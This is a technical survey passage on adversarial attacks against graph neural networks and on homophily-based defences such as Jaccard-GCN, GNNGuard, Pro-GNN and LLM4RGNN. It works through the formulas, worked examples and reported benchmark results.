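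In a GCN, a false link also reduces the weight of the node's own features, because the GCN averages them with the neighbours' features. Some GNNs process a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours, which tends to improve their predictions on heterophilous graphs. GraphSAGE, for example, concatenates the node's own vector with the mean of its neighbours' vectors and learns separate weights for each.

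Zhu and colleagues prove that this helps in a simple case, a linear layer that gives weight $\alpha$ to the node itself and divides $1-\alpha$ equally among its neighbours. If homophily is above $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of classes, and $\alpha$ is larger than the node's share in a plain average, a harmful edge raises the attack loss by less than it would with the plain average. For seven classes, a homophily of 0.81 and four links per node, one heterophilous edge raises the loss by 0.24 with a plain average ($\alpha = 0.2$) and by 0.14 with $\alpha = 0.5$.

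They also tested existing models on Cora. Nettack poisoned the graph with as many changes per target as the target had links. The table gives the percentage of targets classified correctly. APPNP predicts each node's class from its own features, then spreads the predictions along the edges. The SVD defence replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified, low-rank version.

| Model | Own features separate | Clean graph | Attacked graph |
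|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | no | 82.8 | 18.3 |
| GraphSAGE | yes | 82.2 | 36.7 |
| APPNP | yes | 72.2 | 58.3 |
| GCN with SVD | no | 75.6 | 53.3 |
| GraphSAGE with SVD | yes | 77.2 | 71.7 |
| MLP | no edges used | 64.4 | 64.4 |

The separation helps, but on its own it leaves all these models below the MLP, and APPNP also loses about ten points on the clean graph. These are transfer attacks, so an attack designed for GraphSAGE might do more damage.

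Zhu and colleagues partly answer this with certificates, which guarantee (with high probability) that no attack up to a certain size can change a prediction. The certificates apply to a version of each model that takes a vote over many randomly altered graphs. On Cora, they protected predictions against an average of 1.86 added edges for APPNP, 0.13 for GraphSAGE and 0.06 for a GCN. APPNP therefore has a real but small advantage over the GCN, and GraphSAGE has almost none.

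### Replacing an edge with an injected node

An injection attacker can choose the features of a false neighbour as well as its links. Chen and colleagues showed that this makes the attack more powerful but also more conspicuous. To measure how conspicuous it is, they use the feature-based homophily introduced earlier, which they call node-centric homophily, with $r_u$ as the combined features of the neighbours:

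$$h_u = \cos(r_u, X_u), \qquad r_u = \sum_{j\in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j}\sqrt{d_u}}\,X_j, \qquad \cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

Here $X_u$ is the feature vector of node $u$ and $d_u$ is its number of links. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It can be negative because Chen and colleagues rescale the features, which makes some of them negative.

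To compare injection with modification, they start from an edge that a modification attack would add between a target $u$ and some node $v$. The injection attacker creates a new node $w$, links it to both, and chooses its features so that the model's output for $u$ is the same as it would be with the edge. For one layer without $\sigma$, this requires

$$X_w = \sqrt{\frac{3}{\tilde d_v+1}}\;X_v,$$

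where $\tilde d_v$ is the number of neighbours of $v$ before the attack plus one. The injected node is a copy of $v$, scaled down if $v$ has many links. If $v$ has at least one link, the factor is at most 1, so the features stay within the range of the data (provided that the range includes zero).

The attacker can keep these features or replace them with more harmful ones. Chen and colleagues conclude in their Theorem 1 that injection, with an equal or smaller budget, can do at least as much damage as modification. They assume that the GNN is fixed and has no $\sigma$, no node in the graph is isolated, the budgets are small compared with the graph, and both attackers find the best possible attack. For deeper models, the proof treats everything that reaches $u$ through $v$ as if it came from $v$ alone. With $\sigma$ included, the result holds only on average.

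The "equal budget" favors the injection attacker, because one unit lets a modification attacker change one edge but lets an injection attacker add a whole node with two edges and its own features. If the budget counted edges, the mapping would use twice as much of it. The theorem still fairly describes an attacker who can register new accounts but can't alter old ones.

### Why optimised features drift away from the target

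The attacker improves $X_w$ by projected gradient descent. At each step, every feature moves slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, and any feature that leaves the allowed range moves back to the limit. Chen and colleagues argue that the similarity between $w$ and the target never increases during this process, because features that count against the target's class also point away from the target. Their proof works through the two-class case, where $v$ is already the exact opposite of $u$, with a cosine of −1, so the similarity cannot fall further.

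The attacker has some room when there are three classes. In the features that Chen and colleagues use for their proofs, the classes are represented by $(1, -\frac12, -\frac12)$, $(-\frac12, 1, -\frac12)$ and $(-\frac12, -\frac12, 1)$, so any two nodes of different classes have a cosine similarity of −0.5. Let the target $u$ belong to the first class and have one neighbour, which is also of the first class and has no other links. Let node $v$ belong to the second class and have one link. The factor in the formula is then 1, so the injected node starts as an exact copy of $v$.

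To hurt the prediction for $u$, the attacker wants to lower the first feature of $w$ and raise the other two. The first is already at the minimum of −½ and the second at the maximum of 1, so only the third is left to raise. The last column shows the probability of the correct class for a single layer whose weights turn the three features directly into class scores.

| Third feature of $w$ | Cosine of $w$ and $u$ | Homophily $h_u$ | Probability of correct class |
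|---|---|---|---|
| −½ (copy of $v$) | −0.50 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 0 | −0.73 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| ½ | −0.83 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 1 (limit) | −0.82 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Before the attack, $h_u$ was 1 and the probability was 0.69. An ordinary false edge to $v$ would achieve the same result as the first row. Further optimisation gains the attacker another five percentage points, and by the end $w$ is much less like the target than any genuine node could be. A genuine node of the second class is equally dissimilar to the first and third classes, while the injected node combines the second and third classes and is dissimilar only to the first.

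$h_u$ rises before it falls, and the cosine rises slightly at the last step because the first two features are stuck at their limits. The claim that similarity never increases is therefore too strong once the range limits matter, but the overall decline matches what Chen and colleagues describe. On real data, they found that injection created a separate group of nodes with homophily far below the original distribution, while modification shifted the distribution comparatively little. A defence can exploit this by removing the links with the lowest similarity.

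### Injecting real users

*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch et al., 2024) describes an injection attack that left almost no such trace. In a graph transformer, each node can draw on all the others as well as its neighbours. The task was to detect fake news from retweets by classifying whole trees, each with a news item at the root and the users who spread it as the other nodes. The attacker could add users only from other trees in the dataset, with their features unchanged, and the result had to remain a valid tree.

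The attack could still halve a model's accuracy by changing 2% of the edges, and with a budget of 10% it cut the accuracy of one transformer, GRIT, from 98% to 34.5% on political news. Yet Foth and colleagues found no significant shift towards lower node-centric homophily at budgets of 5% and 25%. On celebrity news, larger budgets increased homophily for most models. No attacked graph had lower homophily than the lowest value in the training graphs, so a filter set at that value would have removed nothing.

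They suggest two reasons: the attack didn't optimise features, and the users in these trees were already very similar to their neighbours. The first can't be sufficient on its own, because in Wu and colleagues' experiments Nettack also linked targets to real papers without changing their words, and some of those papers shared no words with the target. The results differ because Cora contains thousands of papers on unrelated topics and the attacker may link to any of them, whereas the retweet data seem to offer few dissimilar users to link to. Different changes may also work best when the attack targets the classification of a whole graph rather than a single node.

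The trace therefore comes mainly from the attacker's freedom to link any two nodes in a varied graph, and being able to invent features makes the trace much stronger. Bahi notes that real adversaries may not be able to change arbitrary edges. A fraudster who can only befriend people in the target's own circle would have few dissimilar nodes to choose from.

An attack will favor dissimilar nodes only if the attacker also has no reason to avoid them, as when the target is an undefended GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues directly attacked several defended models, including GNNGuard, which down-weights edges between dissimilar nodes. The false edges in these attacks were more homophilous than those used against a GCN.

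## Defences that remove edges between dissimilar nodes

Attacks on an undefended GCN mostly link the target to nodes unlike it, so a defender can look for such links and delete them or reduce their weight. These defences, called homophily defences, usually compare nodes' features rather than their labels.

### Deleting edges before training

Wu and colleagues based their defence on an experiment in which a GCN learned a weight for every edge along with its other parameters. They tested it on one paper that Nettack had made the model misclassify with a confidence of 0.998. With learnable edge weights, the model classified the paper correctly with a confidence of 0.912, and most of the paper's links to dissimilar papers ended up with low weights. Wu and colleagues reasoned that deleting such links in advance would work about as well and add no parameters.

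Wu and colleagues' method, Jaccard-GCN, computes the Jaccard similarity between the two papers joined by each link. It deletes links whose similarity is at or below a threshold, then trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. With their threshold of zero, it deletes a link only when the two papers have no words in common.

Suppose a neural-networks paper contains the words "neural", "network", "training" and "error", and has four links.

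| Linked paper | Its words | Shared words | Words in only one paper | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, neural networks | neural, training, weights | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Genuine, speech recognition | speech, recognition | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| False, theory | bound, proof, complexity | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| False, theory | bound, proof, network | 1 | 5 | 0.17 |

Jaccard-GCN deletes the two links with a similarity of zero, one of which is genuine. It misses the theory paper that mentions a network. A threshold of 0.2 would catch that one too, but it would also delete many genuine links. The genuine link that Nettack removed in Wu and colleagues' example had a similarity of only 0.113. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, therefore tried thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1 and chose one using validation data.

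Wu and colleagues tested the defence on 40 papers from Cora. After a Nettack attack, an undefended GCN classified 2.5% of them correctly and Jaccard-GCN 60%. After three other attacks, Jaccard-GCN classified between 62.5% and 77.5% correctly. On the clean graph, the defence lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 80.7%. Wu and colleagues concluded that the defence does not depend on the attack, but none of the four attacks was designed to get past the filter. Mujkanovic and colleagues later attacked Jaccard-GCN directly, adding only edges that the filter would not remove. These edges joined nodes of different classes as often as the edges used against a plain GCN. Papers can therefore share words without sharing a topic, as the last row of the table also shows.

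*Talos*, by Li, Wu and colleagues, objects that Jaccard-GCN checks each edge in isolation. A GCN passes information over several steps, so a node can receive harmful information from a dissimilar node two edges away, even if each edge on the path joins fairly similar nodes. Deleting edges until no dissimilar nodes are within reach of each other would destroy the graph. On Cora, with a threshold of 0.01, *Talos* counts 548 dissimilar pairs among directly linked nodes but 44,799 among nodes three steps apart.

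Their defence, Talos, instead scores each link by its contribution to a "global homophily index",

$$\text{Hom} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \alpha^k \sum_{i,j} (A^k)_{ij}\, J_{ij}.$$

The entry $(A^k)_{ij}$ counts the walks of $k$ steps between papers $i$ and $j$, and $J_{ij}$ is their Jaccard similarity. The factor $\alpha$ gives longer walks less weight and must be small enough for the sum to converge. With $M = (I-\alpha A)^{-1}$, the loss from deleting the link between $u$ and $v$ is roughly proportional to the entry $[MJM]_{uv}$. Talos computes these entries once and deletes the $n$ links with the lowest values, where $n$ is chosen using validation data. It does not change how the GNN is trained.

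No term in the sum is negative, so deleting a link can only lower the index. Although Li and colleagues describe Talos as enhancing homophily, it removes the links that contribute least to the index. A link may contribute little because its ends are dissimilar or because few walks use it. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a false link between two papers with no words in common scores 3.6 if each paper has twenty neighbours identical to itself. A genuine link in the middle of a long chain of identical papers scores only 1.6, so Talos would delete the genuine link first. This bias may do little harm in practice, since attackers prefer false neighbours with few links of their own.

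Li and colleagues suspect that adaptive attacks defeat earlier defences partly because of those defences' narrow view. However, they test Talos against Metattack and a projected-gradient attack, neither of which is designed against it.

### Reweighting edges at every layer

GNNGuard compares nodes again at each layer of the network, using the vectors that the layer receives. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, start with the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ of each linked pair and convert it into a weight:

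$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{j\in N(u)} s_{uj}}\cdot\frac{\hat N_u}{\hat N_u+1}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{\hat N_u+1}.$$

Here $\hat N_u$ is the number of neighbours with nonzero similarity to $u$. If $u$ has three neighbours with cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they receive weights of 0.45, 0.225 and 0.075, and $u$ itself keeps 0.25. A GCN would give each of these four nodes a weight of 0.25 if they all had three links.

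A link usually has a different weight at each end, because each end normalises over its own neighbours. GNNGuard then prunes links by combining $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$ into a score, using learned parameters, and setting the weight to zero if the score is below a chosen threshold. The formulas do not scale up the remaining weights afterwards.

Finally, the layer mixes the result $\hat\alpha_{uv}$ with the weight from the layer before:

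$$\omega_{uv}^{(k)} = \beta\,\omega_{uv}^{(k-1)} + (1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha_{uv}^{(k)}.$$

The model learns $\beta$, except in the first layer, where it is zero. With $\beta = 0.5$, a link that had a weight of 0.05 in the first layer and would otherwise have 0.35 in the second gets 0.2 in the second. Zhang and Zitnik added this memory to keep training stable when a layer prunes many links at once. It may also help because a target and its false neighbour look more alike after one round of averaging, having absorbed some of each other's features, while the weight carried over from the first layer still reflects their original features.

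Zhang and Zitnik removed GNNGuard's components one at a time on the arXiv citation network. Under Nettack, an undefended GCN classified 23.5% of the targets correctly. GNNGuard reached 35% without pruning, 40.5% without memory and 42.5% with both. On Cora it reached 70.5%, against 52.5% for Jaccard-GCN. The model had classified every target correctly before the attack, so these figures should be compared with 100%. Zhang and Zitnik instead compare such figures with the model's accuracy on the whole clean graph (82.6% on Cora) and conclude that GNNGuard largely restores it. Their main experiments use Nettack and Metattack, neither of which is adapted to the defence.

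The normalisation has a weakness: the weights depend only on how the neighbours' cosines compare with one another. Cosines of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 would give the same weights as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A node's only neighbour gets half the total weight however dissimilar the two are, provided the cosine is above zero and the link survives pruning. If the false neighbour in the example had a cosine of 0.9 instead of 0.1, its weight would be 0.375, more than it would get in a GCN.

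Chen and colleagues found that the released code for GNNGuard compares all pairs of nodes, although the method needs only the linked ones. On Cora that means millions of comparisons instead of a few thousand. Their EGuard makes only the necessary comparisons. It also prunes more simply, by dropping every neighbour whose cosine is not above a fixed threshold $\tau$ and normalising over the rest. (The printed formula ends with a softmax, which would give even a dropped neighbour some weight, so it presumably covers only the neighbours that remain.)

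RGAT, their other variant, gives all neighbours above the threshold the same weight:

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{\mathbb 1\{\cos(x_u,x_v)\ge\tau\}}{\sum_{j\in N(u)\cup\{u\}}\mathbb 1\{\cos(x_u,x_j)\ge\tau\}}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. RGAT also rescales each node's vector between layers, which limits how far one extreme neighbour can shift it. However, a false neighbour that barely passes the threshold counts as much as the most similar genuine one.

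In Chen and colleagues' timings on Cora, both variants train about thirty times faster than GNNGuard and about as fast as a plain GCN. All three defences have similar accuracy, between 83.6% and 85.8% on the clean graph. Under attack, they average between 64% and 67%, compared with 36.6% for the GCN. These averages include attacks that Chen and colleagues designed to get past this kind of filter.

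### Learning a new graph

A filter can only delete or weaken links that are already in the graph. Pro-GNN, the defence of Jin and colleagues, learns a whole new adjacency matrix $S$, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pair of nodes, while it trains the GNN. It minimises

$$\|A-S\|_F^2 + \alpha\|S\|_1 + \beta\|S\|_* + \gamma\,\mathcal L_{GNN} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_s.$$

The first term keeps $S$ close to the attacked graph $A$. The second favours few links, and the third favours a matrix of low rank, which roughly means a graph that consists of a few communities. $\mathcal L_{GNN}$ is the ordinary training loss. The last term is feature smoothness:

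$$\mathcal L_s = \frac12\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2.$$

The smoothness term penalises each link in proportion to the difference between the features at its ends. If we ignore the division by degrees, the difference between two papers is the number of words that occur in only one of their word lists. In the table above, the genuine neural-networks paper has a difference of 3 and the first theory paper has a difference of 7, so the term penalises the false link more. Unlike the Jaccard similarity, this count ignores shared words. Two papers with thirty words each and twenty in common differ by 20, while two papers with five words each and none in common differ by only 10.

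Training alternates between updating the GNN's weights and updating $S$. Each update of $S$ takes a gradient step on the smooth terms, shrinks its singular values, subtracts a small constant from every entry, and clips the entries to between 0 and 1. Entries for links between nodes with very different features shrink over many rounds and may reach zero.

Jin and colleagues also ran Pro-GNN without the smoothness term. On Cora with 5% of the edges changed by Metattack, removing the term raised accuracy slightly, from 82.3% to 82.8%. With 25% of the edges changed, removing it lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 56.5%. On PubMed the term made almost no difference at any level, so most of Pro-GNN's robustness there must come from the other terms. The experiments cover Metattack, Nettack and random edges, but no adaptive attack.

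### Asking a language model

In *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a language model to judge whether the texts of linked nodes are related, instead of comparing their word lists. Their defence, LLM4RGNN, starts with OpenAI's GPT-4, which is given the texts of two linked nodes, writes a short analysis, and rates their relevance to each other from 1 to 6. Asking GPT-4 about every possible pair in PubMed would cost an estimated $9.72 million, so Zhang and colleagues collected its answers for 26,518 edges from another citation network. They kept only the answers that rated false edges 1 to 3 and genuine edges 4 to 6, and used these to train a much smaller model, Mistral-7B, to give similar ratings.

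The smaller model rates every link in the attacked graph, and the defence deletes those with low ratings. A second, lightweight network learns from the ratings to predict which missing links would be useful, and the defence adds the most promising ones for each node.

On Cora, Metattack added 1,053 false edges, and the language model caught 951 of them. The deletions alone brought a GCN to 78.7% accuracy. The defence then added 9,878 edges, almost twice as many as the original graph contains, and accuracy rose to 81.4%. On PubMed, the model caught only 57% of the false edges at the same attack strength. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many genuine edges it deleted.

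On their arXiv data, a GCN with this defence was more accurate under the heaviest attack (69.2%) than on the clean graph (68.2%). They suggest that the false edges are useful negative examples for the network that predicts links. Besides undoing the attack, the defence builds a largely new graph from the texts, so part of its robustness comes from topic knowledge encoded in the language model.

Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, but only on PubMed. The attacker could read the model's ratings and added only edges rated 4 or higher. With 10% of the edges changed, the defended GCN kept 84.8% accuracy. An undefended GCN still had 81.5%, compared with 67.5% under Metattack, so the permitted edges were much less harmful. The filter may have forced the attacker to use weaker edges, but a better search might have found more harmful ones among those rated 4 or higher. In their other experiments,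 the defence worked best when it also deleted edges rated 4. If it did so here, it deleted some of the edges the attacker had added.

### Why filters weaken injection attacks

Chen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, without a defence, injecting nodes can do at least as much damage as modifying edges. In Theorem 2, they add a filter that deletes every link whose cosine similarity is at most $s_G$, the lowest similarity of any linked pair in the clean graph. An injection attack then does no more damage than the modification attack from which it was derived.

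The theorem keeps the assumptions of the first and adds others. The features are the idealised class vectors from the earlier example, the modification attack only adds edges, and the injection attack copies its effect and then optimises the new features by projected gradient descent. The proof relies on the earlier claim that this optimisation never makes the injected node $w$ more similar to the target $u$. If the modification attack adds a false edge between $u$ and a genuine node $v$, then $w$ is at most as similar to $u$ as $v is, so whenever the filter deletes the false edge, it also deletes the link to $w$. If both links pass the filter, injection could still be the stronger attack. Chen and colleagues dismiss this case as unlikely, because the attacker would go on optimising until the similarity between $w$ and $u$ fell below the threshold.

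In the three-class example, where nodes of different classes have a cosine of −0.5, a single link between classes in the clean graph sets the threshold at −0.5. The filter deletes the false edge to $v$, whose cosine equals the threshold, and the link to $w$, whose cosine falls from −0.5 to about −0.8. Neither attack affects the target, so the two attacks tie and the theorem holds.

But the filter also deletes every genuine link between classes, which would be about a thousand links in a graph like Cora. If the clean graph had no links between classes, every linked pair would have a cosine of 1 and the filter would delete every link.

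A filter that deletes only links strictly below −0.5 would keep all the genuine ones. It would also keep the false edge to $v$, which lowers the probability of the target's correct class from 0.69 to 0.53, but it would cut off the optimised node and leave the probability at 0.69. Modification then does more damage than injection, in line with the theorem, but only because the injecting attacker optimised $w$ until its link fell below −0.5. An attacker who leaves $w$ as an exact copy of $v$ stays at −0.5, passes the filter, and does as much damage as the false edge.

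The proof also leaves out the injected node's other link, to $v$. Even after full optimisation, $w$ is similar enough to $v$ (a cosine of 0.41) that either filter keeps this link. If $v$'s only genuine neighbour is a node of its own class with no other links, the probability of $v$'s correct class falls from 0.69 to 0.66. The drop is small, but if $v$ is also a target, injection does some damage in a case where modification does none.

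### Where filters fail

The 548 dissimilar pairs that Li and colleagues counted on Cora are about a tenth of its links. These pairs have no words in common, because two papers that share a word can have a similarity below 0.01 only if they contain more than a hundred different words between them, and Cora's word lists are much shorter. Wu and colleagues expected a clean graph to have few such links. If the count refers to the clean graph, as it seems to, their filter deletes about twice as many genuine links as a 5% attack could add. Average accuracy hardly falls, perhaps because the model can still use most papers' other links and their words. But when the filter deletes a paper's only link, such as a citation to another discipline, the model loses all the information the graph provided about that paper.

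Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and Talos cannot restore genuine edges that an attacker deletes. This usually matters less than the false edges a filter misses, because most attacks mainly add edges. Pro-GNN and LLM4RGNN can add edges, but they risk adding wrong ones.

All these comparisons need informative features. The network of political blogs has none, so researchers usually give each blog one unique placeholder feature. Any two blogs then have a Jaccard similarity of zero, so Jaccard-GCN would delete every edge. LLM4RGNN needs a text for every node.

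Features can also mislead these defences when dissimilar nodes normally link. For such graphs, Zhang and Zitnik replaced the features in GNNGuard with counts of the small patterns, such as triangles and stars, that each node belongs to. On synthetic graphs whose classes depend on these patterns, this raised a GCN's accuracy under Nettack from 38.5% to 71.5%. However, the defender has to know in advance which kind of similarity matters, and an attacker who adds links also changes the pattern counts.

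As the threshold rises, a filter deletes more edges, until none are left and the GCN becomes an MLP. Jin and colleagues trained a GCN without any edges for comparison. The table shows percentage accuracy after Metattack changed 25% of the edges.

| Dataset | GCN | Jaccard-GCN | GCN without edges | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.5 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 69.7 |
| CiteSeer | 56.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
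| PubMed | 75.5 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 86.8 |

Jaccard-GCN is far better than the undefended GCN on Cora and PubMed, but on all three datasets it does no better than a model that ignores the graph. Pro-GNN does better than both, so it still gets useful information from the attacked edges, at least against an attack that wasn't designed against it. Comparing a defence only with an undefended GCN doesn't show whether the defence removes the false links or deletes links indiscriminately.

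## Attacks constrained to preserve homophily

Chen and colleagues argue that attacks computed on an undefended GCN make homophily defences look more robust than they are. They changed the attack by requiring injected nodes to resemble their neighbours, and they call this constraint homophily unnoticeability.

### A limit on the shift in homophily

Node-centric homophily compares a node's features with the combined features of its neighbours. Its values for all nodes form a distribution, $\mathcal H_G$ for the original graph and $\mathcal H_{G'}$ for the attacked one. An attack is homophily unnoticeable if

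$$m(\mathcal H_G, \mathcal H_{G'}) \le \Delta_{\mathcal H},$$

where $m$ is a distance between distributions and $\Delta_{\mathcal H}$ is the largest shift allowed. The definition leaves the choice of both open. Its purpose is to make the attacker consider whether a link could plausibly occur in the real graph. Medical papers rarely cite linguistics papers, for example, but an unconstrained attack may add many such citations. The rule doesn't ban dissimilar links outright. Cora already has several hundred links between papers with no words in common, and a limit on the whole distribution leaves room for a few more.

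Nettack can run its degree test on one edge at a time, because an edge's effect on the degrees is known as soon as the attacker picks it. The homophily of an injected node also depends on its features, which the attacker is still optimising. Chen and colleagues point out that this optimisation makes injected nodes so dissimilar to their neighbours that a hard cut-off, which deletes every link that breaks the rule, would delete all the injected links. They chose a penalty instead, though their argument only rules out a check at the end, not a limit applied during the optimisation, such as the one that already keeps feature values within their range.

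### The Harmonious Adversarial Objective

The penalty is part of what Chen and colleagues call the Harmonious Adversarial Objective (HAO):

$$\min_{G'}\; \mathcal L_{atk}\big(f_{\theta^*}(G')\big) - \lambda\, C(G,G'), \qquad C(G,G') = \frac{1}{|V_{atk}|}\sum_{w\in V_{atk}} h_w.$$

$\mathcal L_{atk}$ is the negative of the model's ordinary loss, so it falls as the predictions get worse. $V_{atk}$ is the set of injected nodes, and $C$ is their average homophily. When the weight $\lambda$ is zero, this is an ordinary injection attack. As $\lambda$ grows, the attacker accepts less damage in exchange for higher homophily. Chen and colleagues searched values of $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 8 and required that the penalty not weaken the attack on the surrogate model.

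The definition limits shifts in homophily in both directions, but the penalty always rewards higher homophily. In Computers, a network of products that customers buy together, the average homophily is 0.31, so injected nodes with a homophily near 1 would be unusual too. A filter that deletes only links between dissimilar nodes would not remove their links.

The three-class example from earlier shows the trade-off. The target $u$ belongs to the first class and has one genuine neighbour. The injected node $w$ links $u$ to a node $v$ of the second class. The filter in the last column deletes links with a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less. Before the attack, the probability of the correct class was 0.69.

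| Features of $w$ | Homophily $h_w$ | Cosine of $w$ and $u$ | Correct class, no filter | Correct class, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−½, 1, 1), no penalty | −0.41 | −0.82 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| (⅛, ½, −½), a compromise | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| (¼, ¼, −½), highest homophily | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| (1, −½, −½), a copy of $u$ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Without the penalty, the attack does the most damage to an undefended model and none to a filtered one. The compromise does less than half as much damage but passes the filter. Even the node with the highest possible homophily does some harm, because it lies halfway between the two classes it connects and its link reduces the weight of the target's genuine neighbour.

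### What Theorem 3 proves

Theorem 3 states that, for any $\lambda > 0$, an attack with HAO shifts the homophily distribution no more than the same attack without it, and therefore does at least as much damage to a model with a similarity filter. The theorem relies on the same assumptions as the earlier theorem on filters, including the idealised class vectors.

The proof considers two classes. The attack pushes $w$ away from the target with a force equal to the influence of $w$ on $u$, and the penalty pulls it back with force $\lambda$. Chen and colleagues conclude that the optimisation stops early, where the two forces cancel. In their formulas, however, both forces are constant, so they cancel only if $\lambda$ equals the influence. If $\lambda$ is smaller, $w$ moves away exactly as it would without HAO. If it is larger, $w$ moves towards the target and can end up as a copy of it. A copy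 works against the attacker because it raises the probability of the correct class to 0.71, while an unpenalised attack that the filter deletes leaves it at 0.69. The theorem therefore cannot hold for every $\lambda$.

In practice, the forces change with the features. For instance, the penalty's pull weakens as $w$ comes to resemble its neighbours, so a moderate penalty weight can lead to a compromise. The proof gives a plausible reason for HAO to work, but the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

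### Optimising links and features in turn

Earlier injection attacks usually choose the links on the assumption that the features will later do as much harm as possible. With HAO they stop short of that, so Chen and colleagues optimise the two alternately. Their attack AGIA works as follows:

1. It starts with random links and features.
2. It holds the links fixed and adjusts the features to improve the HAO objective, returning any value outside the allowed range to the limit.
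3. It holds the features fixed, gives each possible link a weight between 0 and 1, and adjusts these weights along the gradient.
4. It keeps the links with the highest weights, up to the limit for each injected node, and repeats from step 2 with new random features.

The third step leaves out the homophily penalty because it made the results worse. HAO therefore influences an injected node's features but does not directly influence which nodes it links to.

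Two related attacks, MetaGIA and ATDGIA, choose links differently. MetaGIA uses a gradient that accounts for how the features would respond to a change in the links. ATDGIA adapts TDGIA, an earlier attack that picks vulnerable targets by a formula. ATDGIA favours nodes with few links and uncertain predictions, and skips those the model already misclassifies.

### Results against homophily defences

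Chen and colleagues tested these attacks on 38 models and six datasets: Cora, CiteSeer, arXiv, Computers, the academic network Aminer and a network of Reddit posts. Many of the models combine several defences. All the attacks are evasion attacks computed on a three-layer GCN, and the attacker doesn't know which model or defence they will face. On Cora, the attacker may inject 60 papers with up to 20 links each. That adds only 2.2% more papers but up to 23% more links.

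For homophily defences, the score is the highest accuracy that any of them keeps under attack, so an attack does well only if it lowers the accuracy of all of them. The table gives percentage accuracy on Cora, without HAO and then with it. PGD places its links at random and optimises only the features. The third column shows EGuard, the faster version of GNNGuard, combined with adversarial training and layer normalisation, which rescales each node's vector. RobustGCN stabilises a GNN's internal vectors and does not filter links by similarity.

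| Attack | Best homophily defence | EGuard with two further defences | RobustGCN | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.74 | 83.48 | 84.63 | 84.74 |
| PGD | 83.08 → 52.60 | 82.53 → 77.99 | 63.20 → 62.60 | 61.09 → 56.63 |
| MetaGIA | 83.61 → 49.25 | 82.68 → 69.49 | 63.53 → 69.83 | 60.56 → 58.51 |
| AGIA | 83.44 → 47.24 | 82.75 → 75.25 | 62.67 → 61.59 | 60.10 → 53.79 |
| TDGIA | 83.44 → 56.95 | 83.13 → 77.93 | 71.34 → 73.38 | 66.86 → 65.22 |
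| ATDGIA | 83.07 → 42.18 | 82.57 → 74.43 | 66.96 → 70.30 | 61.14 → 58.13 |

On Cora, the best homophily defence loses two or three points without HAO. With HAO, it always falls below an MLP, which gets 61.75%, and under ATDGIA it falls almost 20 points below. The strongest attack with HAO also brought the best homophily defence below the MLP on CiteSeer, Computers and arXiv, the other datasets with attacks on the whole test set. PGD with HAO is enough to do this on Cora, even though PGD places links at random, so the filters' earlier success depended mostly on the features of the injected nodes.

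The second column covers only defences that use the filter without these additions. EGuard with adversarial training and layer normalisation kept between 69% and 78% accuracy under the five attacks with HAO, so not every model with a filter drops to 42%. This doesn't prove that the combination is robust, because none of the attacks was designed against it.

### Smaller gains on average, and losses without a defence

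HAO lowered the accuracy of the best homophily defence on Cora by 26 to 41 points, but it lowered the average accuracy of all 38 models by only 1.6 to 6.3 points. One reason is that HAO weakens some attacks on models without a filter. For example, MetaGIA reduced RobustGCN's accuracy to 63.5% without HAO, but only to 69.8% with it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that HAO gives up some damage to undefended models, and more as $\lambda$ increases. Liu, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, measured both effects. They averaged the results for three undefended GNNs and for three homophily defences. On the version of Cora from the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, TDGIA with 5% extra nodes left the undefended models with a score of 0.874, and adding HAO raised the score to 0.929. For the defended models, HAO lowered it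 from 0.989 to 0.902. (These scores seem to be relative to performance on the clean graph, since no GNN classifies 98.9% of Cora correctly.)

On Chameleon, a graph in which only 26% of the links join nodes with the same label, adding HAO to ATDGIA also reduced the accuracy of the best homophily defence, from 62% to 37%. HAO measures homophily by features rather than labels, which helps explain this result, since the average feature-based homophily on Chameleon is 0.62, slightly higher than on Cora. However, adding HAO to PGD made that attack less damaging on Chameleon, with average accuracy across all the models at 38% instead of 33%.

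### A realism constraint, or an attack on filters?

Chen and colleagues argue that attacks without HAO take a shortcut by using links that would hardly ever occur in a real graph. This is a convincing criticism of the earlier tests, because the same budget that barely affected the filters pushed their performance below an MLP's once the attacker took similarity into account.

The evidence that HAO makes an attack realistic is weaker. Chen and colleagues set no value for the permitted shift $\Delta_{\mathcal H}$ in their experiments. Instead, they propose using homophily defences to check the constraint, so that an attack that gets past them roughly counts as satisfying it. The defences used to judge whether an attack is unnoticeable are therefore the same ones the attack was meant to test.

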